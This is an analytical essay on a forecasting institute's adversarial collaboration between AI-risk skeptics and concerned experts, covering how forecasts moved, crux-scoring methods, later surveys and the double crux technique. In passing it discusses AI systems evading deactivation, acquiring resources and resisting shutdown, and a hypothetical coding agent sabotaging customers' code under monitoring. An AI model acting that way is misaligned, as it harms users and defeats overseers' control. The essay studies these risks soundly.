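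Most of the discussion took place in writing on an online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for possible cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. At one call every two weeks, each person spent only about four hours speaking to opponents. Much of the remaining time went into forecasts on 37 questions, which FRI developed from the best of about 250 possible cruxes suggested by participants and staff.

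Rosenberg and colleagues print several of the exchanges under aliases. In one of the more productive ones, Flint, a skeptic, wrote that an AI would have to see humans as worse than worthless to put so much effort into killing all of them. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if the job took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources. Flint said it would. Claire, another skeptic, pointed out that people mostly leave ants alone but might not if wiping them out took so little effort. Pascal would have become less worried on learning that extinction would always be difficult for any AI. They had found a claim that mattered to both sides, although nothing due to happen by 2030 would settle it.

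Eve, a skeptic, and Wesley, from the concerned group, had a harder time. Eve posted an essay by an AI engineer about the thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity to make as many paper clips as possible. The engineer argued that developers build limits into the goals they train systems on, so that an absurdly large number of paper clips would score worse than a sensible one. Wesley replied sixteen days later that worried researchers mostly didn't hold the view under attack, and linked to a paper on why AI systems with limited goals might still seek power. Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching", and Wesley suspected that Eve had just searched the paper for a keyword. Three days later, with nearly half of the project over, Eve took the blame for the heated exchange, and Wesley suggested that they try to agree on a precise question.

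### What happened to the forecasts

| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics' range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Two of these figures look slightly wrong. The concerned participants' eleven final forecasts, which Rosenberg and colleagues list in an appendix, average 23.4%, not 23.8%. The lowest starting forecast is listed as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, but the skeptic who gave it reported typing one in ten million instead of one in a million. Somebody probably added a percent sign to the probability 0.0000001. Neither discrepancy affects the medians.

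The groups' median forecasts moved towards each other, but both means fell. Among the concerned, six people lowered their forecasts, five kept them and nobody raised one. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected the typing error.

The "mild convergence" that Rosenberg and colleagues report in the medians rests on two people's updates. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because the person in the middle made exactly that change. If that person had not moved, the median would have stayed at 25%, whatever the other five who moved had done. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, also because one person made that change.

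People with high forecasts affect the means more. One participant who went from 60% to 30% accounted for more than half of the fall in the concerned group's mean. The skeptics' mean fell because drops by their two most worried members, from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%, outweighed a third member's rise from 0.4% to 1.1%.

The directions of the changes are more informative than either average. If the other side's case had been persuading the skeptics, most of them should have raised their forecasts, but five raised them and four lowered them, which is about what chance would produce. In the concerned group, all six who changed their forecasts lowered them. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of that would have been 1 in 64. Something other than chance was probably lowering their forecasts, though it could have been a piece of news that all six had heard.

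### The reasons people gave

FRI asked participants to explain their updates. The table groups these updates by the main reason each person gave and leaves out the six people who ended where they began.

| Main stated reason | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation or public attention to AI risk | 60% to 30%; 25% to 20%; 21% to 18% | 3% to 2% |
| Discussion in the project | 65% to 55% | |
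| Further thought or evidence about the risk | 22.9% to 17.5% | 0.4% to 1.1%; 0.1% to 0.12%; 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Closer reading of the question | | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Consistency with their other answers or expectations | | 1.5% to 1%; 0.2% to 0.1%; 0.000001% to 0.0001% |
| Typing error | | 0.0000001% to 0.0001% |
| No reason for the overall change | 4% to 2.4% | 0.1% to 0.02% |

The concerned group's forecasts lost 55 percentage points in total, 38 of them from the three participants who cited regulation or public attention. Two of these three were responding to events rather than to a skeptic's argument. One cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, writing that a slowdown in AI research had become more likely as public opinion shifted, most recently with a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. The other, whose final forecast was the group's median, went from 25% to 20%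 because people had taken the risk even more seriously in the preceding months than this participant's fairly high expectations.

The third case is less clear. This participant went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which their original estimate had left out. Outside events may have prompted this, but the project may have too, since some skeptics argued that society would respond to the danger and one of the longer forecasting questions was about regulation.

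Only one concerned participant said outright that the project's discussions had lowered their forecast of an existential catastrophe. This person went from 65% to 55% after putting more weight on futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone soon. They now gave about 10% to a takeover that people survive, which the question didn't count as an existential catastrophe. This brought them closer to the skeptics' median on extinction, but they were about as worried as before that humans would lose control.

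Another concerned participant had reasoned from what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. They found evidence that the record was less bleak than they had thought, and lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5%. They didn't say in their explanation whether someone in the project had pointed out the evidence to them.

The skeptic whom an argument most clearly persuaded later reversed their view. They had raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Learning that someone in the discussion was much more worried than they had expected also influenced them. After the project formally ended, however, they decided that regulation would probably restrict open-source work and cause AI to stagnate. Their final forecast was 2%, down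 from 3% at the start.

The skeptic who went from 0.4% to 1.1% made the largest upward move in percentage points. They had become concerned that conflict might break out while AI systems are gaining control over people but aren't yet clearly superior, as when a rising power challenges an established one. They also now thought it more likely that an AI would have no connection with humans at all. Both ideas are close to what the concerned group had been saying for weeks, so the group may well have persuaded the skeptic, even though the skeptic attributed the change to "considerable thought".

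Other skeptics mostly made small corrections to their forecasts. One went from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed later, and after learning how worried some AI developers were. While preparing for a call with an opponent, they worked out that the economic collapse in the definition would mean the death of at least 85% of humanity, and lowered their forecast to 0.2%. Another had been deliberately "hedging up" at 0.2%. This person had got an answer about a hundred times lower from a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the path to catastrophe into steps, so they halved their forecast.

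Fifteen people deliberately changed their forecasts, and two of them credited the discussions with changing their view of the risk. One of those two reclassified some outcomes, and the other later reversed the change. A few of the rest may have been persuaded without saying so, but an opponent's argument could probably have caused only a handful of the updates at most.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields also have a mixed record. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs as a result.

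In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars reported a shift in about 34% of answers and no shift in 24%. In 41%, they said it was complicated, often because both theories had changed a little. At least some of these scholars had run studies together and had new data to react to. The 2023 participants had arguments, other people's forecasts and the news, so there was less reason to expect their beliefs to change much.

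### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the project, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The researchers then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the arguments its opponents gave for that side. If the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other, these lists should have differed.

The two groups mostly gave the same account of each side's views. Both reported the skeptics' view that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry has too little evidence. Both reported the concerned group's view that AI is progressing fast, that alignment is hard, and that developers have reasons to be careless. One skeptic, Blake, wrote the concerned group's case in the voice of one of its members, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental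 convergence.

The skeptics' arguments differ only slightly from what the concerned group thought they believed, but the differences involve timing and AI's likely goals, which Rosenberg and colleagues list among the main sources of the disagreement. The skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing extinction, and that there is little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. The researchers' summary of the concerned group's account includes neither point, although one concerned participant singled out the delay in bringing AI into the economy as the skeptics' most interesting point.

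The concerned group argued that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. The skeptics' version of the group's case leaves this out and adds that people should prepare for extreme dangers even when they are unlikely, which someone can accept while still putting the danger at 0.1%.

The test was also lenient. FRI's own staff judged the match by reading the answers, and a participant could pass by repeating a familiar argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing. A stricter version would mix genuine statements with opponents' imitations and ask members of each group to tell them apart.

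Wesley easily listed skeptical arguments in the survey, including the difficulty of killing literally everyone, but on a call with Blake still couldn't see how Blake's reasoning led to such a low estimate of extinction risk. Blake said that current safeguards for AI didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, yet put the chance of extinction at about one in a thousand. "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that," Wesley said. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a huge number of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake replied that this was maybe a fair description. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humans, and they ran out of time.

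FRI asked participants for their opinion of the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or worse. Some participants added that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement as the explanation in their summary, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The skeptics clearly knew the main arguments by the end, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the explanation, but it is harder to say whether either side understood the reasoning behind the other's arguments.

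Karger told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the explanation can be rejected, though he accepts that readers may disagree. He said there was no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000. That is true, but an eight-week project can't provide much evidence against the idea either.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups came much closer on questions that one participant had suggested, in which FRI asked about a wider range of severe harms over a much longer period. These harms included human extinction through AI, whether by accident, misuse or the AI's own intent. They also included AI halving the human population, or causing such misery that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country at the time, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

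| | Concerned median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No severe harm within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that the concerned group put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. These figures come from subtracting the fourth row from 100%. Adding up the skeptics' three periods instead gives nearly 40%. The medians of separate questions don't have to add up to 100%, because a different person may be in the middle each time. The groups are close on either calculation.

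The two groups also agreed that AI would probably become very capable this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Karger said in the interview that he hadn't expected the groups to agree on this, and warned that they may have pictured different things. An AI that only just meets this definition could leave much work to people, while one that far exceeds it might leave none.

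That would help explain the 405-year gap between the two dates for AI displacing humans. FRI asked three skeptics about the gap in follow-up calls. From these calls and the written explanations, it found that skeptics expected the last remaining tasks to be hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, and expected robots to improve more slowly than software. They also thought society might decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. Three of the eleven skeptics answered that AI would never displace humans in this way.

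The groups agreed less about severe harm than their totals suggest, because they feared different things. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 12%, and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. But the skeptics gave higher chances to widespread misery without mass death. For misery that people cause by misusing AI, the skeptics' median was 4% and the concerned group's was 2%. For misery that AI causes without anyone intending it, the medians were 2.5% for the skeptics and 1% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% is for outcomes that humanity survives. FRI didn't ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so the 30% and the 40% may refer to quite different outcomes.

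The concerned group also thought the best case was more likely. It gave a 38% chance to a world in which people use powerful AI and rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with the skeptics' 13.5%. The skeptics gave higher probabilities to ordinary futures, including a 20.4% chance that people develop powerful AI but don't use it widely.

These answers don't show that anyone changed their beliefs, because FRI asked the questions only once. The skeptics may have thought 30% was about right before they read Karnofsky. The survey does show that asking about 2100 makes the two groups look further apart than they are about AI's dangers in general. Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had assumed that people who weren't worried about AI trusted humanity to handle it well, and she was alarmed to learn that many of them just expected the trouble to come later.

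During the project, Pascal guessed that the concerned group saw this as an unusually dangerous century while the skeptics expected a fairly steady risk from one century to the next. The survey only partly supports this, because the skeptics also expected a dangerous period, lasting until about 2200. Their medians imply a risk of roughly 10% per century until 2100, 12% in the century after that, and then only about 3% per century for those who get that far.

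## Near-term cruxes and the updates participants said they would make

The 2023 participants hardly changed each other's minds, but many could name events that would change their own. FRI asked both groups for possible cruxes whose outcomes would be known by 2030, and turned the best suggestions into forecasting questions. It used the answers to calculate how much people expected to change their beliefs, which may differ from how much they would.

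For each crux (C), a participant gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (U) if it did. FRI didn't ask for the probability of catastrophe if the crux failed to happen. It worked that out from the participant's overall estimate, since the two conditional estimates must average back to it:

P(U given not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)] / [1 − P(C)]

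Some answers were incoherent because they implied a higher risk than the participant's own overall estimate. Suppose a skeptic whose overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.1% gives an event a 20% chance and says they would raise that estimate to 1% if it happened. The risk from that scenario alone is 20% of 1%, or 0.2%, which is twice the overall estimate. FRI dropped thirteen incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

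Every two weeks, FRI picked roughly eleven of the 250 or so suggestions, quickly wrote them up as questions, and asked for "flash" forecasts that took about ten minutes each. This produced 33 of the 37 questions, so most of the results rest on about ten minutes' thought per question. The other four got fuller definitions and about an hour of each participant's time. Three of them closely resembled flash questions, and the fourth, on economic growth, ran to 2070.

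### Scoring a crux

FRI's version of the value of information (VOI) uses log scores. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so better forecasts score closer to zero. Suppose that learning something moves a person's estimate from b to a, and that a is the right probability. Their score should then improve, on average, by

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)],

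which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI averages this improvement over the two ways the crux can turn out:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

The answer to the most informative question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who gives the catastrophe a probability of p, that question's VOI is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). FRI reports the VOI of other questions as a share of this maximum.

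Rosenberg and colleagues give two invented examples. The table works them through with logarithms to base 10, which reproduce FRI's own figures.

| | Concerned example | Skeptic example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average of the two | 1.24% + 23.76% = 25% | 0.674% + 0.328% = 1.002% |
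| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Both averages equal the starting estimate, apart from rounding. This would be true for any real participant too, because FRI calculates the fourth number from the other three.

The examples are modeled on a real result. When FRI took each participant's most informative question, the median share of the maximum VOI was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures probably overstate how informative the cruxes were, since the best of three dozen hasty answers is often best partly by chance. The example skeptic also starts at 1%, while the median skeptic was at 0.10%, where the maximum VOI is only 0.0034.

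Still, 5% of the maximum can mean a large change in belief. The concerned person in the example has a one-in-five chance of falling from 25% to about 6%, a larger change in log-odds than any concerned participant made during the project. The share is low because someone at 6% or 30% is still very unsure whether a catastrophe will happen.

### What would move each group

The table gives the concerned group's median before the slash and the skeptics' after it. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not satisfy the averaging rule.

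| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk estimate if it happens | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0.00% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
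| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |

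Each group's best crux for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. These cruxes are of little help in finding out what would persuade those people, although it may be reasonable to treat peers' opinions as evidence.

Participants had limited trust in the other side's experts. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their views at all if the researchers became less worried. One of them, Gus, said the researchers seemed to think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so any update would depend on why they had changed their minds. The concerned group gave superforecasters' opinions more weight than the skeptics gave alignment researchers' opinions, and it expected more changes of mind in both camps.

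Other cruxes mattered to one side only. Both groups put the chance of an agreed solution to the alignment problem at 5%, but such a solution would lower the concerned group's median to 2% and not change the skeptics'. Every concerned participant would worry less if the US government adopted at least four of twelve AI policy ideas published by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, but the median skeptic wouldn't. The skeptics cared more about lethal technology, which fits their argument that killing everyone is hard.

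Some events would greatly alarm the skeptics but scored poorly as cruxes because the skeptics thought them so unlikely. Their median estimate of AI risk would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but they gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance. Their low starting estimates also limited how likely they could think a large update was.

Six questions, some of them on popular subjects, had no value for the median person in either group. One was about faster US growth, which many participants saw as having little connection with AI risk. Some also thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising. The other five were about AI-written articles and apps, a partisan split over AI, compulsory testing of AI systems, and two versions of instrumental convergence.

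One question required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, which Ume, from the concerned group, thought would be easy to produce. Instrumental convergence was central to the debate, so the question's wording was probably at fault.

A score of zero can also simply mean that someone entered the same number twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public data release from the project, includes an example from Eve, a skeptic. Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of the AI-assisted cyberattacks described in one question at 15%, then kept the catastrophe estimate at 3% if the attacks happened. Eve may have thought it through and decided that cyberattacks are irrelevant, or may have judged in ten minutes that the effect was too small to bother with.

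The exact ranking is not very reliable. FRI tested it by resampling its participants into many groups of eleven. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top, but much of the skeptics' ranking was noise. Even the skeptics' top crux, about superforecasters, ranked above each other question in only about three-quarters of the samples.

### The strongest shared crux

The crux that narrowed the gap most was about ARC Evals (now called METR), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether it or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting.

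FRI ranked shared cruxes by the value of discrimination (VOD). For two people with estimates a and b, it measures disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a). This equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds, so it combines the two scales on which the two groups' movements can look so different. VOD is today's disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know about the crux:

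VOD = disagreement now − [P\*(C) × disagreement if C + (1 − P\*(C)) × disagreement if not C]

P\*(C) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. FRI multiplies their odds together, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means they should end up closer together, and a negative VOD means further apart.

In the report's example, one person puts the probability of AI doom at 60% and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) with 99% probability. Another puts them both at 1%. If AGI arrived, both would put doom at 60%. If it didn't, the first would stay at 60% and the second would fall to 0.4%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero with AGI and about 1.53 without it. Using a compromise probability of 50% for AGI, the expected disagreement is about 0.77 and the VOD is about 0.52.

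The results for real pairs were less clear-cut. FRI scored the evaluation crux for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Blake and Yael were the median pair by share of disagreement removed.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
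| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22.17%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the crux should cut the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have applied the 5.35% fall in the VOD measure of disagreement to the 22.7-point gap. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

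If the evaluator found these abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, and the gap between them would widen. Resolving the crux should still narrow the gap on average, but only because the evaluator is more likely not to find the abilities, in which case Yael would become less worried.

The narrowing also depends on their disagreement about the crux itself. Neither can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If they had agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap in points would therefore have been the same as it is now, and the VOD couldn't have been positive. So a crux can only be expected to bring two people together if they disagree about how likely it is, which means FRI was in effect looking for short-term questions that the two sides would forecast differently.

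Blake's reaction was unusually mild. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave it only a 1% chance, compared with the concerned group's 25%. FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux. On this question their median VOI rose about 120-fold, so the concerned participants had reason to think the skeptics would change their forecasts more than the skeptics themselves expected.

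The evaluation crux, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was best for more than seven. Of the other cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues single out whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. Both groups saw such a drop as a sign that AI might be improving itself.

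Resolving some cruxes should widen disagreement. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't update in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

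### One event, several readings

Participants often agreed that an event mattered but not on whether it would be good or bad news. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, Xander, from the concerned group, would add ten points to their risk estimate because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe, also concerned, would be a bit less worried because testing would be good enough to catch such behaviour. Riley saw both effects and didn't know how they would balance out. James, a skeptic, noted that a model might only just pass, and that a model that shows an ability in a test won't necessarily use it to harm anyone.

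Economic growth divided people even more evenly. If world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten participants would raise their estimates of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would keep them. Stella, from the concerned group, reasoned that such growth would mean people had found a way to control very capable AI, while others took it as a warning of how powerful AI had become. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum, but learning the answer would increase disagreement for the median pair.

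FRI asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Participants could read this as asking about the effect of the event alone or about everything the event would reveal about the world. For example, a new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took the broader reading. If so, participants who gave a higher estimate conditional on a new law didn't necessarily think the law would be harmful.

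People may also picture different events when they read the same words. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a minor lab result that technically qualifies. Their answers would differ even if both would react the same way to the same real event. More precise definitions would help, but *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a forum post that discusses FRI's method, notes that people often disagree because they see the world differently. A shared list of events may leave out what matters most to one participant.

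There is also some evidence that people misjudge how they will react to future events. The concerned participants often expected policy cruxes to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of regulation or public attention. Participants also gave the estimate they would hold if at least 15% of Americans in a poll named AI as the country's most important problem. The concerned group's median answer was 25%, no lower than its initial median, although shifting public opinion had helped to halve one member's estimate.

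### Better questions from expert interviews

The cruxes may have been weak because FRI hadn't found the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way of looking for them. A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters each traced a plausible path towards human extinction from AI by 2100, usually with three dates along the way. At each date, they looked for an event that was at least 10% likely and would change their estimate of the extinction risk a lot.

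The team wrote 75 forecasting questions based on these interviews and used one-minute forecasts to help choose a shortlist. Eight superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each shortlisted question. All eight had taken part in the 2023 collaboration, so they already knew the arguments well. Eleven experts on AI risk answered a few questions each.

For events by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The most informative was whether AI systems would deprive many people in some country of basic freedoms or resources, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum value of information. The highest score overall was 6.34%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments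 failing to respond effectively.

These scores look better than the 2023 groups' top scores, but they are means and the earlier ones are medians. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a single extreme answer can dominate such a mean, and that one strong opinion raised the score for the question about lost freedoms. Every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it.

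That question would also reduce the ratio between the groups' average extinction estimates from 67 to about 10, while widening the gap from about 17 percentage points to 29. The superforecasters would multiply their initial estimate of 0.25% by about thirteen, and the experts would roughly double their initial 16.8%.

The study also incidentally tested how well people can guess what would change someone else's mind. FRI asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well to help pick questions for them. These stand-ins' choices were a poor guide to what the experts found informative. A question about AI making purchases on its own came second among the experts' cruxes for 2030, even though FRI had drawn it at random from those that both the superforecasters and the stand-ins ranked in the bottom half.

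Almost all the updates in the study are ones participants expected to make. It reports only one actual change, in a later survey, when two superforecasters slightly revised their estimates and the group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.26%.

### A crux for acceleration but not for catastrophe

METR and FRI found a much stronger crux in a pilot survey in August 2025, but for a narrower question. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Effective compute would need to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

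| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

If AI beat the researchers, the gap would shrink by about 80% in percentage points and 85% in log-odds, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. These pilot figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% in the 2023 project, because they assume the condition is met, while the 5% averages over the crux happening and not happening.

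Easier tests wouldn't have the same effect. Neither group would learn much if AI beat humans at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey would think acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

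The two groups agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. For each of four extreme events in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups would raise their estimates by similar proportions if progress sped up, but even a tenfold acceleration wouldn't close the gap. In the XPT follow-up, assuming the arrival of general intelligence also left most of that disagreement in place.

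However, the two groups may have understood the acceleration differently. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters disagreed among themselves about this. Even superforecasters who shared the experts' interpretation could still doubt that artificial general intelligence would transform the world, because of physical limits and human intervention.

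## Dialogues and double cruxes between AI researchers

FRI paid its participants by the hour and repeatedly asked them for numerical estimates. AI researchers who disagree about risk usually talk informally instead. A few have published their conversations, and in some of these they deliberately looked for cruxes.

### How double crux works

The best-known structured crux exercise is double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit, teaches at its reasoning workshops. Two people who disagree look for one claim on which both their positions depend, so that learning whether it is true would change one person's mind.

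Suppose Ana and Ben work for a company that has built an AI agent for writing software. Ana wants to delay its release and Ben wants to release it next month. They first agree to discuss the timing of the release, because "is AI dangerous?" is too vague to settle. Each then works out alone what would change their mind. Ana worries about job losses and about the agent sabotaging customers' code. She notices that she would agree to the release despite the job losses if the company's monitoring caught nearly all the sabotage. Ben has mostly talked about what customers want, but he would wait if the monitoring missed a lot of sabotage.

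Ana and Ben compare their reasons and find that both positions depend on how well the monitoring works. They ask colleagues to plant 200 pieces of sabotage in the agent's work. Ana promises to concede if the monitors catch at least 196, and Ben if they catch fewer than 160. If the result falls in between, the disagreement continues. If they couldn't run such a test, they could look for weaker evidence about the monitoring, or treat the monitoring as a new disagreement and repeat the exercise.

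The test could settle the release without much effect on what either of them thinks about AI catastrophe. Suppose Ana puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and sees a one-in-three chance that this kind of monitoring fails. Her estimate would rise to 22% if it fails and drop to 19% if it doesn't. If the monitors do badly, she learns a lot about monitoring, but her risk estimate rises by only two points.

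People who say they "updated" after such a conversation may therefore mean different things. They may have changed their risk estimate, or only a narrower belief, such as whether monitoring works. Or they may just understand their opponent's view better without agreeing with it. Before-and-after forecasts like FRI's would detect only a changed risk estimate.

CFAR's staff have been fairly modest about the method. CFAR's essay introducing it describes its execution as "somewhat in flux". In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the material preliminary and tentative. He also notes that the handbook has no chapter on finding cruxes in one's own beliefs, which CFAR taught in a separate class before the one on double crux.

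Sabien writes that the method is based partly on Aumann's agreement theorem. Under the theorem, two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. People who keep disagreeing must therefore either fall short of the ideal somewhere or have started from different priors. Different priors are a serious possibility for AI risk, where people disagree about how far to trust theory when there is little to observe.

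The evidence that double crux changes minds is mostly testimony from people who teach it. In *How much will you bet that there aren't better strategies*, someone from CFAR defends it against possible alternatives as the best all-around bet, citing their own experience and CFAR's. Dan, also from CFAR, thinks some kinds of conversation have a good chance of leading to important updates if they focus on cruxes. These teachers have watched many attempts, but they also have reasons to remember the successes.

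There seems to be no controlled test comparing double crux with ordinary conversation of the same length. The comparison would matter even if double crux did well, because looking for a crux gives people a goal other than winning the argument, and another friendly task might do as much good.

### What the 2021 conversations changed

One of the fullest published records of such dialogues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects AI to kill everyone unless something very unlikely happens. Between September and November 2021, he argued in online chats with more hopeful researchers, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. MIRI published nearly 200,000 words of logs, almost unedited.

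In its overview of the logs, MIRI lists the dates and main arguments but not any participant's probability of catastrophe before or after the discussions. Published dialogues usually omit these probabilities, so readers can mostly count only the changes that participants chose to mention.

Published dialogues are also a selected sample, because people have to agree to argue in public and then think the result worth posting. Nobody knows how many private conversations went better or worse. The people in MIRI's chats already worked on AI safety or took it seriously, and they disagreed about how hard the problem was. We therefore can't tell from their conversations what would happen if one of them spent three months arguing with a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.1%.

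#### Ngo and Yudkowsky

In the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how to align AGI. Ngo says he is unsure how hard it will be and considers a broad range of difficulties possible. He adds that the past decade's evidence on some of the most important variables suggests it will be easier.

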